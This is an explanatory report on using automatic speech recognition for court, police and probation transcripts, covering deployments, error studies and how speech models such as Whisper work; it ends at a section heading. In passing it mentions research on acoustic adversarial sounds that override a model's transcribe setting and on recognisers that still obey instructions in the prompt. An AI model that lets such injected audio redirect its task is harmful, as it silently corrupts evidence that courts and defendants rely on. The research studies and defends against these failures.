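# Automated transcription as legal evidence: undetected errors, task switches and manipulated output

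## What legal transcripts are for, and where speech recognition now produces them

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) software converts recorded or live speech into text. Courts, police forces and probation services in several countries now use it for work once done by stenographers and typists, or by judges and officials taking notes. Some of the text becomes evidence, some becomes the record of a hearing, and some stays in a file as working notes. People who were not in the room may later rely on any of these texts without listening to the audio.

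A recording keeps the sound of speech, including pauses, tone and unclear words, while a transcript is one written version of the words. The linguist Fraser (2022), in *A Framework for Deciding How to Create and Evaluate Transcripts*, compares a transcript to a map, which never fully describes the territory and is worth only as much as it helps its users. Transcribers must decide whether to keep false starts and hesitations, and whether to spell dialect as it sounds or in standard form. Two people rarely produce the same text from the same recording, and linguists who teach transcription treat identical transcripts as a sign of copying.

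Fraser describes transcription as a process with three stages: someone captures a record, someone turns it into text, and someone else interprets the text. This account disputes the common belief that transcription mechanically copies sounds into spelling. Each stage can draw only on what the earlier ones preserved, so an early error tends to persist into the interpretation.

### Four kinds of transcript

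The most familiar legal transcript is the official record of a hearing. Stenographers have worked in English courts since the 1700s, according to Fraser, but typing from audio is gradually replacing them. In the Crown Court, which tries serious crime in England and Wales, contracted companies now produce the transcripts. In many American courts, a court reporter makes the transcript and certifies it as correct. Appeal judges, the parties, journalists and victims then rely on it. Fraser thinks courts mostly handle these transcripts well, though users often complain that typing from audio gives worse results than live stenography. Managers assume that having the audio makes the job easy, so they hire less qualified people and split recordings among them, and nobody learns the context of a case.

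Records of police interviews go through more steps before they reach court. Three officers described the process to the House of Lords Public Services Committee in September 2025 (*Police transcription*, 2025, published as uncorrected evidence). A police typist types up the interview. The officer in charge of the case checks the text and gives the court a statement confirming the check. Prosecution and defence then agree which parts matter, and in court a prosecuting barrister and a police officer usually read those parts aloud as question and answer. That police officer may not have been at the interview.

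Detective Inspector Richard Kempshall told the committee that this deprives jurors of tone and intonation, and that review often compounds errors instead of correcting them. He had encountered multiple transcript errors in a trial the week before. Superintendent Mark Kenny of Greater Manchester Police described the defence's ability to compare the text with the recording as a safeguard.

These human-made records are often not verbatim. Harrington (2023), in *Incorporating automatic speech recognition methods into the transcription of police-suspect interviews*, describes records, usually made by untrained transcribers, that summarise large sections of the interview and paraphrase the speaker's words. Practice varies by force. The Metropolitan Police in London types interviews verbatim, while typists at North Yorkshire Police sometimes get a note on what they must type word for word and what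 they can summarise.

The third kind is covert and incidental recordings, such as those from a hidden microphone, doorbell camera or dashcam. Nobody placed the device to get clear speech, and the result is often "indistinct audio", in which listeners cannot reliably make out the words without help. Investigators commonly write the transcript with their suspicions already in mind, and jurors read it as a guide while they listen. The defence may dispute it or commission another. Fraser groups these transcripts with those of police interviews as a source of systemic problems that threaten justice. In 2022 Fraser judged automatic transcription useful only for fairly clear speech with well-separated turns, and only after careful human editing.

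Captions, the fourth kind of transcript, allow the least time for checking. Live captions let a deaf or hard-of-hearing participant follow a hearing as it happens. The American court reporters' association NCRA (2024) lists live captioning among the jobs of human captioners, who type on stenographic machines in real time. Software now produces live captions too. For The Record, a company that sells recording systems to courts, promotes automatic captions on courtroom screens and tablets as an accommodation that staff can switch on at once, and presents them as an addition to the official record. A witness who depends on captions answers the question shown on the screen, so a caption error can affect the testimony. Automatic captions on a video exhibit pose a different problem, because jurors read the words while hearing the speech and may not know that software wrote them.

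### Silent behavioural substitution

Much of the concern about ASR is about single wrong words. There is another kind of failure, in which a system set to transcribe does a different job and nothing in the output says so. "Silent behavioural substitution" is a descriptive phrase for this and not an established term. It takes five forms, illustrated here with invented examples:

- Translating: a suspect answers in Spanish, and the transcript contains a fluent English sentence with no note that it is a translation.
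- Inventing: a witness reads a document in silence for ten seconds, and the transcript has the witness saying "Yes, I remember that."
- Omitting: a witness says "It was him," then adds quietly "I think," and the last two words are missing, with no mark for a gap.
- Tidying: "I never, I mean, I did push him, but he" becomes "I did push him."
- Summarising: four minutes of halting denial become "I wasn't there and I don't know who was," set out as though the suspect had spoken that sentence.

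In every example the text still looks like a transcript, with ordinary punctuation and perhaps speaker names and times, so a reader without the audio has no particular reason to doubt it. A summary labelled as a summary is not a substitution in this sense, however bad it is. The distinction matters because several tools now in use both transcribe and summarise.

### Use in England and Wales

At the start of 2025, HM Courts and Tribunals Service, which runs the courts, finished testing AI transcription in the Immigration and Asylum Chamber, the tribunal that hears appeals against immigration and asylum decisions. In *Criminal Proceedings*, a parliamentary answer from January 2026, the courts minister Sackman (2026) said the service was piloting ways for all courts and tribunals, including criminal courts, to use the technology. The minister promised "robust processes" for identifying, challenging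 and correcting errors before AI transcripts are provided more widely, but did not describe those processes.

The chamber has since moved beyond testing. The Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, with figures to September 2026, lists a tool called Judicial Transcribe as in national use there. It converts evidence, arguments and oral decisions into structured case notes and hearing records in real time. The Justice AI Unit's *Justice Transcribe in Courts* describes the purpose as replacing manual note-taking so that judges can attend to the people in front of them. A judge preparing a decision may therefore start from notes that software wrote. Many appellants in this tribunal give evidence through an interpreter, so the recording contains two languages.

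Crown Court transcripts are at an earlier stage. In April 2026 the Ministry of Justice announced, in *AI court transcripts to boost access to justice for victims*, a study of whether its in-house tool, Justice Transcribe, could meet the accuracy standards that the contracted companies work to, faster and at lower cost.

*Judge allows counsel to record and transcribe proceedings* (Rose, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Judge Nicholas Rimmer at Southwark Crown Court let all six barristers in a case record the proceedings and transcribe them by machine. They had applied together under rule 6.9 of the Criminal Procedure Rules because they wanted to concentrate on live evidence, much of it about technical exhibits, and still have an accurate note afterwards. Rimmer called the step "something of a leap into uncharted territory" and gave one reason for it: the Crown Court, unlike courts in Australia,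 does not reliably offer instant daily transcripts.

Under the judge's strict conditions, counsel may use the recordings only for trial work, must not share them, and must delete them as soon as practicable after the trial. They may transcribe the recordings only offline on the device or through Plaud.ai, an outside service whose security the court had considered. No recording may go to a company for training a language model. As Rose reports them, these conditions all concern security and use, and none sets a standard of accuracy or requires counsel to check the transcript against the recording. The transcript is the barristers' own note and has no official standing, but Rimmer expected it to improve the accuracy of what counsel tell the court about the evidence, and counsel will presumably rely on it for that.

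The largest use by volume is in probation. Justice Transcribe records, transcribes and summarises supervision meetings between probation officers and people serving sentences in the community. According to the Ministry's explorer, more than 12,000 officers have the tool, and it summarised over 1.5 million meetings between 7 October 2025 and 14 September 2026. These are case records, not court transcripts, but the Ministry is also piloting a related tool that drafts notes of the interviews behind pre-sentence reports, which courts consider before passing sentence. Practitioners review and refine the draft. The government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a scheme under which public bodies publish how such tools work, and the explorer lists the records for all three tools as pending.

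The best evidence on police use comes from two forces' answers to the same seven freedom of information questions. The Metropolitan Police said that automatic transcription of suspect interviews went live on 24 April 2024, using software from Axon, an American supplier of police equipment. The force was also testing whether it could automate statements from body-worn video and witness interviews. It still employed 139 typists, including those who type from paper, and had no formal written guidance for transcribers. North Yorkshire Police, which had eight typists, said it did not use automatic transcription "at this time". Neither force gave the share of interviews that software transcribes. In September 2025 a Metropolitan Police sergeant told the Lords committee about typists who spend around a day on 30 minutes of audio, so typists were evidently still transcribing recordings.

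### Use in the United States and Ireland

American state courts differ widely, and no national count of ASR use seems to exist. In Court News Ohio's *Technology Helps Court in Lawrence County Deliver Timely Transcripts*, Tina Riedel, a court reporter at a county court in southern Ohio, describes using it. Riedel puts the digital recording of a hearing into the software, which drafts an hour's worth of text in under 15 minutes. Riedel then checks the draft against the whole recording and corrects it before certification. Separate microphones at the bench, the witness box and the counsel tables help by letting Riedel isolate one voice.

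"Nothing is certified straight from AI," says the court's judge, Andrew Ballard, who considers the software nowhere near accurate enough. Riedel finds the drafts quite reliable overall, except when a lawyer and a witness go back and forth. Those passages are often too hard to clean up, so Riedel deletes them and types them again. Much testimony takes this form, so the drafts are least reliable for evidence that an appeal may depend on.

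The Williamsburg Independent's *State court center studies AI transcription benefits and risks* (2026) reported in October on a 2026 study by the National Center for State Courts, a nonprofit that advises state courts. The article described AI-assisted transcription as a promising tool for courts that want to make transcripts easier to get. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Oversight of AI in Courts Act* (2026), a bill drafted in March, would create a task force to report within 18 months on whether speech recognition affects the quality or accuracy of court records.

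Ireland plans a more limited use of speech recognition. TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026) describes the DAR AI Assistant, which the Irish Courts Service tested on recordings from courthouses across the country and is now moving to a small live pilot. Judges and staff will use it to find passages in long recordings, such as one exchange in a five-hour sitting. The service does not intend it to replace its outside transcription companies, and will tell users to check the text against the audio before relying on it. A wrong word may therefore make a search fail, but the recording remains the authority.

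### Why courts and police want it

Cost is the most visible reason in England and Wales. A member of the public who wants a Crown Court transcript needs a judge's approval and then pays a company for each block of 72 words. MPs gave examples in a Commons debate of March 2026, which Westminster Brief reprints from Hansard. A rape victim whose psychiatrist had suggested reading the transcript was quoted £7,500, a man whose nephew had been murdered faced £22,000, and a woman in another case faced over £30,000. Each region's courts use a single company, so applicants cannot look for a lower price. Approval alone can take weeks, and victims have only 28 days to ask for a review of a sentence they think too lenient. More than 200,000 people had signed the petition for free transcripts that led to the debate. From spring 2027 victims will get the judge's sentencing remarks free, but not the rest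 of the trial transcript.

ASR would reduce only part of that cost. The justice minister Jake Richards told the same debate that transcripts also need manual anonymisation, so that no combination of details identifies a protected person, and that current technology cannot safely automate this. He called it "paramount that court transcripts are perfect". Steve Barclay, an opposition member, warned against letting the perfect become the enemy of the good, which is a serious argument for someone who now gets no transcript. A victim who wants to understand a trial can tolerate errors that an appeal court cannot, but a transcript made for the victim can later be used in an appeal. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, welcomed the Crown Court study in New Law Journal's *AI transcripts put to the test* (2026), but asked for courts to keep the audio so that accuracy can be checked.

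The other pressure is a shortage of staff. Greater Manchester Police had not recruited a typist in over a decade, Kenny told the Lords committee, and in London vetting can take up to a year, by which time applicants may have found other work. In the United States, 68% of judges and court professionals reported staff shortages in the past year in a 2025 survey of state courts by the Thomson Reuters Institute and the National Center for State Courts (NCSC). In the 2026 survey, half of respondents reported rising caseloads, more complex cases and persistent backlogs, according to NCSC's *Meeting operational demands in a changing environment*.

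A hearing without a court reporter may leave no record at all. Two legal nonprofits told the California Supreme Court that the shortage of court reporters had become a "crisis" for low-income litigants, according to Law360's *Court Reporter Shortage A 'Crisis,' Calif. Supreme Court Told*. They asked for a right to electronic recording in civil cases when no live reporter is available. A ruling could affect more than a million hearings a year, according to KFI AM 640's *California Court Case May Change Court Transcript Future* (2026). If these hearings were recorded, software could turn the recordings into draft transcripts for appeal courts that would otherwise have nothing to read.

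### Published figures on accuracy and on time

Of these deployments, only the Irish one has a published error rate. Most of the other figures are about time.

| Deployment | Use of the text | Accuracy | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irish courts, DAR AI Assistant | Searching recordings | 2.2% word error rate | No figure |
| Immigration and Asylum Chamber | Judges' notes and hearing records | "Strong accuracy", no figure | "Faster" decisions, no figure |
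| Probation, Justice Transcribe | Case records | No figure in the usage releases | 10 minutes per meeting, assumed |
| Lawrence County, Ohio | Draft of the certified record | No figure | About 50%, estimated by staff |
| Metropolitan Police | Suspect interviews | No figure | No figure |

The Irish result is a word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in a careful human transcript. TheStory.ie reports 585 errors in more than 30,000 checked words, or less than 2%. A rate of 2.2% would fit about 26,600 words, so the two numbers probably rest on different counts. Either rate is low, but it still means roughly 200 errors in every 10,000 words, and the published figures do not show which words were wrong. The service found that poor audio reduced accuracy more than regional accents did.

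The figures for time saved in probation are less firm than they look. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) multiplies 1.2 million meetings by an assumed saving of ten minutes each to reach about 200,000 hours, with the caveat that this ignores summary quality. Press coverage of *Productivity improvement*, a case study of the tool by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, gives a larger figure of 450,000 hours a year. Scottish Legal News, for example, reports it in *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* (2026) as an estimate of what the tool could save. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice transcribe report* (2026) shows that a figure of this size comes from a model of expected use, not observed savings. Saving 450,000 hours at ten minutes a meeting would take 2.7 million meetings a year. The Ministry of Justice also reports a 75%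 cut in note-taking time from its early probation pilots, and a staff rating of 4.5 out of 5.

Time savings don't show that a transcript is accurate, because checking takes time. Riedel's 50% saving in Ohio already accounts for the time spent listening to the entire recording. An officer who skims a draft and files it will save much more time, so that officer's result looks better if only hours are measured.

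## How a speech model produces text and what tells it to transcribe

How much checking a machine transcript needs depends partly on how the software produces it. The best-documented example is Whisper, a speech model that OpenAI released in 2022 and that many other products now build on. Its encoder turns sound into numbers, and its decoder turns those numbers into text.

### From sound to text

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes how software prepares a recording for a speech model. The software converts the recording to 16,000 measurements a second and divides it into 30-second segments. It then splits each segment into 25-millisecond windows that start 10 milliseconds apart, so neighbouring windows overlap. For each window, it measures the energy of the sound in 80 frequency bands. This produces a spectrogram, a grid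 of numbers with frequency on one axis and time on the other. A full segment has about 3,000 columns, one for each window.

The encoder merges these columns into about 1,500 positions, one for every 20 milliseconds, and passes them through a stack of layers that output numbers rather than text. In each layer, every position takes in information from the rest of the segment, so the numbers for one syllable also reflect the speech before and after it.

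The decoder produces tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it uses the encoder's numbers and the tokens already produced to give every token in its vocabulary a probability. In the simplest procedure, the software adds the most probable token to the text and repeats the step until the decoder produces a token that marks the end.

OpenAI's own procedure for long recordings keeps five candidate texts at once. If the result has a low average probability or repeats itself too much, the software tries again with some randomness in the choice of tokens. A second run over the same difficult passage can therefore produce different words, so the other side in a case may be unable to reproduce the transcript. The software can also give the decoder the text of the preceding segment, which may help resolve an unclear word but also lets an error in one segment affect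 the next.

Raina and Gales (2024), in *Controlling Whisper*, write the process as a formula:

$$P(y \mid x, T) = \prod_{m} P(y_m \mid y_1, \ldots, y_{m-1}, x, T)$$

Here *x* is the recording, *y* is the complete output text, and *y_m* is the *m*-th token of that text. The tokens before it are *y_1* to *y_(m-1)*. *T* is the task setting, the instruction that specifies the model's job. The vertical bar means "given", and ∏ means "multiply these together". If a text has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the whole text has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

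The task setting, *T*, appears in every term, so it affects every token the decoder writes. Every term after the first also includes the earlier tokens. Once the decoder has written a wrong word, it predicts later tokens partly from that word, so the rest of the sentence tends to fit it.

### The task setting

The decoder's text begins with a few tokens that readers normally don't see. The first marks the start of a transcript. The second names the language, one of 99, which the model can detect from the audio. The third sets the task, either transcribe or translate, and a further token can switch off timestamps. The decoder continues from these tokens just as it does from words it has already written.

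One set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts) can both transcribe and translate because OpenAI trained it on examples of each task. The company collected 680,000 hours of audio with existing transcripts from the internet and used software to check whether the speech and text were in the same language. If they were, the pair became an example of transcription. Speech in another language paired with English text became an example of translation, and OpenAI discarded all other mismatched pairs. The translation examples came to about 125,000 hours.

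In training, the transcribe token came before transcripts and the translate token before translations, so the model learned to produce different text from the same sound depending on which token it is given. It has no separate translation component that a court's supplier could remove. It learned to translate only into English, so an unwanted translation would look most natural in an English-speaking court.

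Whisper's format also allows only one language token per segment. This works poorly for interpreted hearings, because a 30-second segment can easily contain a question in English and an answer in Arabic.

In an invented example of how the two settings work, a suspect says in French "Je ne l'ai pas poussé" ("I did not push him"). For simplicity, the table treats each word as one token.

| Step | Set to transcribe | Set to translate |
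|---|---|---|
| 1 | Je | I |
| 2 | ne | did |
| 3 | l'ai | not |
| 4 | pas | push |
| 5 | poussé | him |

At step 1, both columns have the same recording and differ only in the task token, which is enough to make "Je" the most probable word in one and "I" in the other. From step 2 onwards, the decoder also uses the first word it produced, which makes a change of language mid-sentence less likely.

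Both versions keep the denial, but the English one adds a detail the suspect did not give. The French "l'" can refer to a man, a woman or a thing, and "him" picks one of them. Even the French version involves a small choice, since "poussé" and the feminine "poussée" sound the same. An officer who reads only the English cannot know that "him" came from the software.

An operator who chooses the transcribe setting will usually get a transcript, but the setting is only one of several influences on the output. Raina and Gales showed in experiments that a short artificial sound before the speech can override the setting.

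### Written prompts in place of tokens

Newer systems often attach a speech encoder to a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. The encoder processes the sound, an adapter converts the result into a form the language model accepts, and the language model writes the output. The formula stays the same, except that *T* is now a written prompt. The paper's examples include "Transcribe the speech", "Translate the speech into French" and "Detect the gender of the speaker".

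Whisper has two task settings, whereas a user can prompt the language model to do anything it has learned to do. The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes a family of models that can write a Chinese dialect in its own words or translate it into Mandarin, label the speakers, or answer questions about a recording, depending on the version and the instruction.

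Some versions also accept an instruction to "polish" a transcript. The model then removes fillers and repetitions and resolves self-corrections, so "I left at nine, no, ten" would presumably become "I left at ten". This is convenient in a text message, but in a police interview the correction may be the most important part of the answer.

Alibaba produced much of the training material for this feature by having a language model rewrite existing transcripts, then filtering out rewrites that lost or added meaning. The speech model learned to go straight from the sound to the tidy version, so it produces no rougher draft that someone could save and compare, as a product that tidies in a separate step does. Anyone who wants the speaker's actual words has to transcribe the recording again with polishing switched off.

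Developers know this flexibility carries a risk. The *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, describes a recogniser trained only to transcribe and to ignore instructions in the prompt. Its raw output also starts with a label that names the language, or with "None" if it detects no speech. This training helps but does not always work. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which the model still translated mixed-language speech or followed an instruction.

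### Why likely words win

Radford and colleagues call Whisper's decoder an "audio-conditional language model". Like any language model, it has learned which words tend to follow which, but its predictions also depend on the sound. The learned word patterns are a large part of why such systems work so well, because sound alone cannot distinguish "their" from "there", and in a noisy room it may not distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty".

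The same knowledge can outweigh the sound. Suppose a speaker says "a bowl of white lice" and, to use invented numbers, the audio fits "lice" twice as well as "rice", but "rice" is 50 times more likely after "a bowl of white". The odds are then 25 to 1 in favour of "rice", which the speaker didn't say. If the audio were clear enough to fit "lice" a thousand times better, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of "lice". *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) makes the general point that the less the audio separates the candidate texts, the more the result depends on which text was more likely beforehand. A fluent transcript therefore deserves the least trust when the audio is indistinct.

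*Beyond Transcription* (Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 700 sentences spoken by a synthetic voice. Each contained an unexpected word that sounds like an expected one, such as "white lice" in place of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 cases (22%). Qwen2-Audio, which uses Whisper's encoder but has a large language model as its decoder, did so in 251 (36%). The sentences were designed to provoke this error, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often it occurs in ordinary speech. The difference between the two systems suggests that a stronger language model biases the output more towards likely text.

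Both the decoder and the encoder contribute to the errors. Glazer and colleagues also replaced parts of the encoder's internal activity with activity recorded when the input was white noise. In 130 of Whisper's 153 errors, at least one such replacement restored the word actually spoken. So the encoder, which many researchers had assumed to process only sound, also carries information about which words are likely.

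In the French example, losing one word can turn the suspect's denial into a grammatically correct admission. In casual speech people usually drop the "ne" and say "Je l'ai pas poussé" ("I didn't push him"), so only "pas" marks the negation. If a cough covers that word, what remains is "Je l'ai poussé" ("I pushed him").

A speech model also picks up patterns from its training transcripts. Early versions of Whisper tended to add speakers' names, almost always wrongly. Many transcripts on the internet include these names, so the model had learned to predict them even though 30 seconds of audio rarely reveals who is speaking. OpenAI removed this tendency with extra training on transcripts without names. Such frequent errors were easy to notice, but a tendency to leave out hesitations would be much harder to spot.

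### What plain text leaves out

A finished transcript does not include the task token or prompt, or the probabilities of the words. A word the decoder gave a 99% probability looks the same as one it gave 40%.

A speech model may transcribe a word correctly while relying little on the sound of that word. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the audio of a word with silence and measured how far the model's probability for that word fell. They tested six systems on three collections of recordings. The probability fell by no more than half for 33% to 49% of correctly recognised single words, depending on the system (36% for Whisper).

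The system could often have written these words even if the speaker had skipped them or said something else. They were not necessarily guesses, though, since the surrounding audio still supported them.

Word error rates do not show this. The most accurate system in the test, Granite Speech, had one of the highest shares of weakly supported words, at 44%. A court that chose software by error rate alone could end up with the system that relies most on context.

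*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) describes a related problem in recordings of 13 young British men with regional accents. The recordings were of good quality, but the three linguists could not reliably make out 69 passages. A variant of Whisper wrote words for 57 of them and skipped the other 12 without marking the gaps. A careful human transcriber would have marked all 69 as "unintelligible".

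Whisper calculates some values that might serve as warnings, including the average probability of the text and a separate probability that there was no speech. Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, found them poor at identifying invented text. A detector built on these values scored 23.6% on F1, a measure that combines the share of inventions a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. A detector that used the decoder's internal activity scored above 60%. A product using such a detector would have to record that activity while transcribing, because nobody can recover it from the text alone.

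### Recognisers with no task setting

Older recognisers had three separate parts, as Harrington and colleagues explain. An acoustic model matched the audio to speech sounds, a pronunciation model matched those sounds to written characters, and a language model assembled the characters into words and longer stretches of text. These systems made far more mistakes than current ones, with word error rates of around 20% to 30% in 2005. Like current systems, they favoured likely words, so wrong but plausible words are an old problem. They could not translate or summarise, because each part had one fixed job.

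Some current designs are limited in a similar way. One type, CTC, assigns a piece of text or a blank to each short slice of audio, then merges repeats and deletes the blanks. The output follows the recording from start to finish. Another type, the transducer, adds a small component that takes account of the text so far. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied one English recogniser of each type and found that both invented fluent text, but rarely. Neither model has a token or prompt that could tell it to do anything except transcribe. According to the paper, these two types dominate commercial speech recognition, so a court's supplier could easily find one.

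The disadvantage is some loss of accuracy. Meta offers its Omnilingual recogniser both as a CTC model and with a language-model decoder. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) reports an average word error rate across five European languages of 5.8% for the CTC version and 4.4% for the other, although the CTC version runs about seven times as fast. Whether the extra errors are acceptable depends on the use. For an interview in which the suspect may switch languages, a few more visible mistakes could well be preferable to one fluent translation that nobody notices.

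### The stages around the model

A commercial product has other stages besides the speech model. It may include any of those below, and each can change the record in a different way. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Stage | What it does | How it can alter the record |
|---|---|---|
| Speech detection | Finds the parts of the recording that contain speech and drops the rest | A quiet "no" disappears before the model processes it |
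| Word lists and context | Supplies likely names, technical terms or earlier text | An unclear name becomes a name on the list |
| Speaker labelling | Divides the text among the voices | An officer's suggestion appears as the suspect's answer |
| Punctuation and formatting | Adds sentence marks and writes numbers as figures | "I pushed him?" becomes "I pushed him." |
| Clean-up by a language model | Removes fillers, repetitions and false starts | A hesitation or a change of story disappears |
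| Summary | Condenses the text, often under headings | "I don't think I was there" becomes "denies being there" |

Different systems divide these stages differently. OpenAI designed Whisper to combine several jobs that separate programs used to do, and it adds punctuation itself. Alibaba's newer models can also label speakers and tidy the text. Combining stages simplifies the product but leaves an expert fewer intermediate versions to examine when the parties disagree about a word.

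The *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* notes that the model's speaker labels only separate the voices within one recording and do not identify anyone. A person or another piece of software has to decide which voice is the officer and which is the suspect. If that decision is wrong, the transcript can attribute a confession to the wrong person even when every word is correct.

Live captions can change after someone has read them. The streaming version of Alibaba's model shows provisional text while a person is still speaking, then replaces it once the utterance is complete. A deaf witness might answer a question as it first appeared on the screen. If the product saves only the corrected version, the record would show a sensible question followed by a puzzling answer.

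The summary comes last, so it can inherit an error from any earlier stage. It is also the part busy staff are most likely to read. Harrington and colleagues point out that when software produces a summary, the human check may cover only that summary, and they give Justice Transcribe, the probation tool, as an example. An officer can correct the summary from memory soon after a meeting, but the transcript may still contain the error when someone else opens the file a year later.

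## How wrong words change the meaning of testimony

Most published claims about the accuracy of speech recognition, including the 2.2% from the Irish courts, are word error rates, which count every wrong, missing or extra word equally. In testimony, one wrong word can reverse an answer while ten others change nothing, so a low rate does not show that the transcript preserves the witness's meaning.

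### How word error rate works

To calculate the rate, someone first listens carefully to the recording and writes a reference transcript. Software then lines up the machine transcript with it, word by word, and counts the differences:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

*S* is the number of word substitutions (a wrong word in place of the right one), *D* the number of deletions (missing words) and *I* the number of insertions (extra words). *N* is the number of words in the reference transcript.

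Harrington and colleagues illustrate the problem with the sentence "I was at home". It has four words, so any single error gives an error rate of 25%.

| Machine transcript | Error | WER | Effect if the sentence is an alibi |
|---|---|---|---|
| He was at home | One word substitution | 25% | The alibi now belongs to someone else |
| I was home | One deletion | 25% | None |
| I was not at home | One insertion | 25% | The speaker has given up the alibi |

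The word error rate can also make a transcript look worse than it is. If the software writes "going to" where the reference transcript has "gonna", the difference raises the rate, although it would not mislead any reader. In one recording the software wrote "some of us" for "summer's". The standard method counts this as three errors (one word substitution and two insertions), but they come from a single mistake. Insertions can also push the rate above 100%. If a witness says "No" and the transcript reads "No, I don't know", the rate is 300%.

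The standard rate also does not cover who was speaking. Reid, Abeyta and colleagues (2026), in *AI vs. human transcription*, compared AI transcripts of 176 body-camera videos from a large American police force with human-edited versions. The AI transcripts contained much of the same wording but were noticeably worse at identifying who said it, especially when several people were talking. The researchers consider such transcripts suitable for searching large collections of footage, but not for uses that depend on who said what.

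Researchers have developed scores meant to compare meaning instead of words. SemDist and BERTScore, for example, convert both texts into lists of numbers and measure how close the lists are. This should reduce the penalty for "going to", but the score is hard to interpret, and the importance of a word depends on the case. Transcribing "gun" as "gum" matters far more in a robbery investigation than in a chat about shopping.

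Published averages also combine results for easy and hard speech. Harrington and colleagues report that on 25 November 2026, the top systems on the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking, had average error rates of around 4.4%. The best system got about 2% of words wrong when people read aloud, but 5% to 12% when they spoke spontaneously. Witnesses and suspects mostly speak spontaneously, so the higher range is relevant to them.

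### Errors in clear recordings

Harrington and colleagues looked at what the errors were. Their recordings were about as favourable for transcription as real conversation gets. Thirteen men aged 19 to 29, from Bradford and Leicester, had sat in a quiet room, each with his own microphone at the neck, and talked in pairs about daily life, hobbies and cultural heritage. The linguists kept about five minutes of each man's speech, without the other speaker, or roughly 65 minutes in all.

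They transcribed the recordings with CrisperWhisper, a variant of Whisper whose developers say it captures hesitations well and adds less text that nobody said. All three linguists then corrected the output in turn, over several rounds, to produce the reference transcript. When the software mistranscribed a whole phrase, they counted one error instead of several.

They found 1,341 errors, which made up around 10% of the content. That is about one error every three seconds.

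| Type of error | Share | Approximate number | Spoken words | Machine transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | 59% | 790 | "I did look at that" | "I didn't look at that" |
| Deletion | 37% | 500 | "haven't had the thrill of putting lights on" | "haven't had the" |
| Insertion | 4% | 50 | "I don't know- pop culture is-" | "I don't know what pop culture is" |

In the last example, the speaker broke off one sentence and began another. By adding "what", the software joined the two unfinished thoughts into a complete statement that the speaker doesn't know what pop culture is. Many insertions harmlessly corrected grammar, such as "for a long time" in place of "for long time", but this one created an answer the speaker hadn't given.

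Pronouns accounted for over a quarter of the deletions, and around 30% of deletions occurred where the speaker hesitated, repeated a phrase or broke off. In the longest deletion, the software left out eleven seconds of speech, around 50 words.

The linguists then judged whether each word substitution kept the original meaning, whether it made sense in context, and how similar it sounded to the words actually spoken. In 88.5% of cases, the original meaning was lost. Many of these errors were nonsense, such as "You sport less time" for "You support Leicester". A reader will probably notice nonsense like this, even if only the recording can show what was said.

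Fluent errors are harder to detect. In 26.5% of word substitutions, the wrong words changed the meaning, made sense in context and sounded like what the speaker had said. A reader has no reason to question such an error, and a listener who checks the audio hears something close to the transcript.

Word substitutions made up 59% of the 1,341 errors, or about 791, and 26.5% of those, or about 210, were plausible and changed the meaning. Over 65 minutes, that is 3.2 such errors for every minute that one person speaks. At that rate, if a suspect spoke for 20 minutes during an interview, the transcript would contain about 65 of them.

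The rate depends on how strictly one judges a change of meaning. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, an earlier conference abstract by Harrington, Wormald and Buckley on the same recordings, counted only considerable changes. By that standard, 32.4% of word substitutions changed the meaning but still made sense, and 63.4% of those sounded similar, so about 20% of substitutions met all three conditions, instead of 26.5%. With the same number of word substitutions, the rate would be about 2.5 a minute.

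Whether a change of meaning matters depends on the context. The later paper counts "I don't know that" in place of "I didn't know that" as a loss of meaning, because it moves the speaker's ignorance from the past to the present. The difference wouldn't matter in most conversations, but it could be the central question in a fraud case about what a director knew when signing the accounts.

Investigations depend on pronouns, which made up 17.3% of the words the software replaced, more than any other class. In casual speech a pronoun is often a single unstressed vowel, so the software has little sound to identify it by. In 17 places it replaced one pronoun with another in an otherwise correct passage, such as writing "both of you" instead of "both of us". In a police interview, that error would remove the speaker from the account of the event.

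The software was also inconsistent with names. It got "Bradford" right 12 times out of 16, and at other times wrote "Baffin", "Brazil" or "profile". It got "Leicester" right 8 times out of 13. A reviewer who sees the correct name on page one can't assume it is correct on page five. Even the transcript with the fewest errors had two wrong place names.

The total of 1,341 excludes the 69 unintelligible passages because the linguists had no reliable words to compare with the output. The software filled 57 of these passages with words. In a disputed recording, lawyers would probably argue most about passages like these, and a word error rate cannot cover them.

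It is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. The study tested one system on casual conversation between young men from two cities, and the system's developers have since replaced it with a new version. The judgements about meaning and sense were partly subjective. The linguists did not judge deletions and insertions in the same way, so 210 is not the total number of harmful errors.

Some features of the study probably make the count too low for real interviews. Each extract had one voice and clean sound, while an interview has at least two voices and often a poor microphone. The linguists also built their reference transcript by correcting the machine's text, and missed several errors in the first rounds despite their training in phonetics. But software tends to do better with standard accents than with those in the study. An error rate of around 10% is well within the range of the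 best current system on spontaneous speech, so CrisperWhisper does not seem an unusually poor choice.

### United States v. Smith

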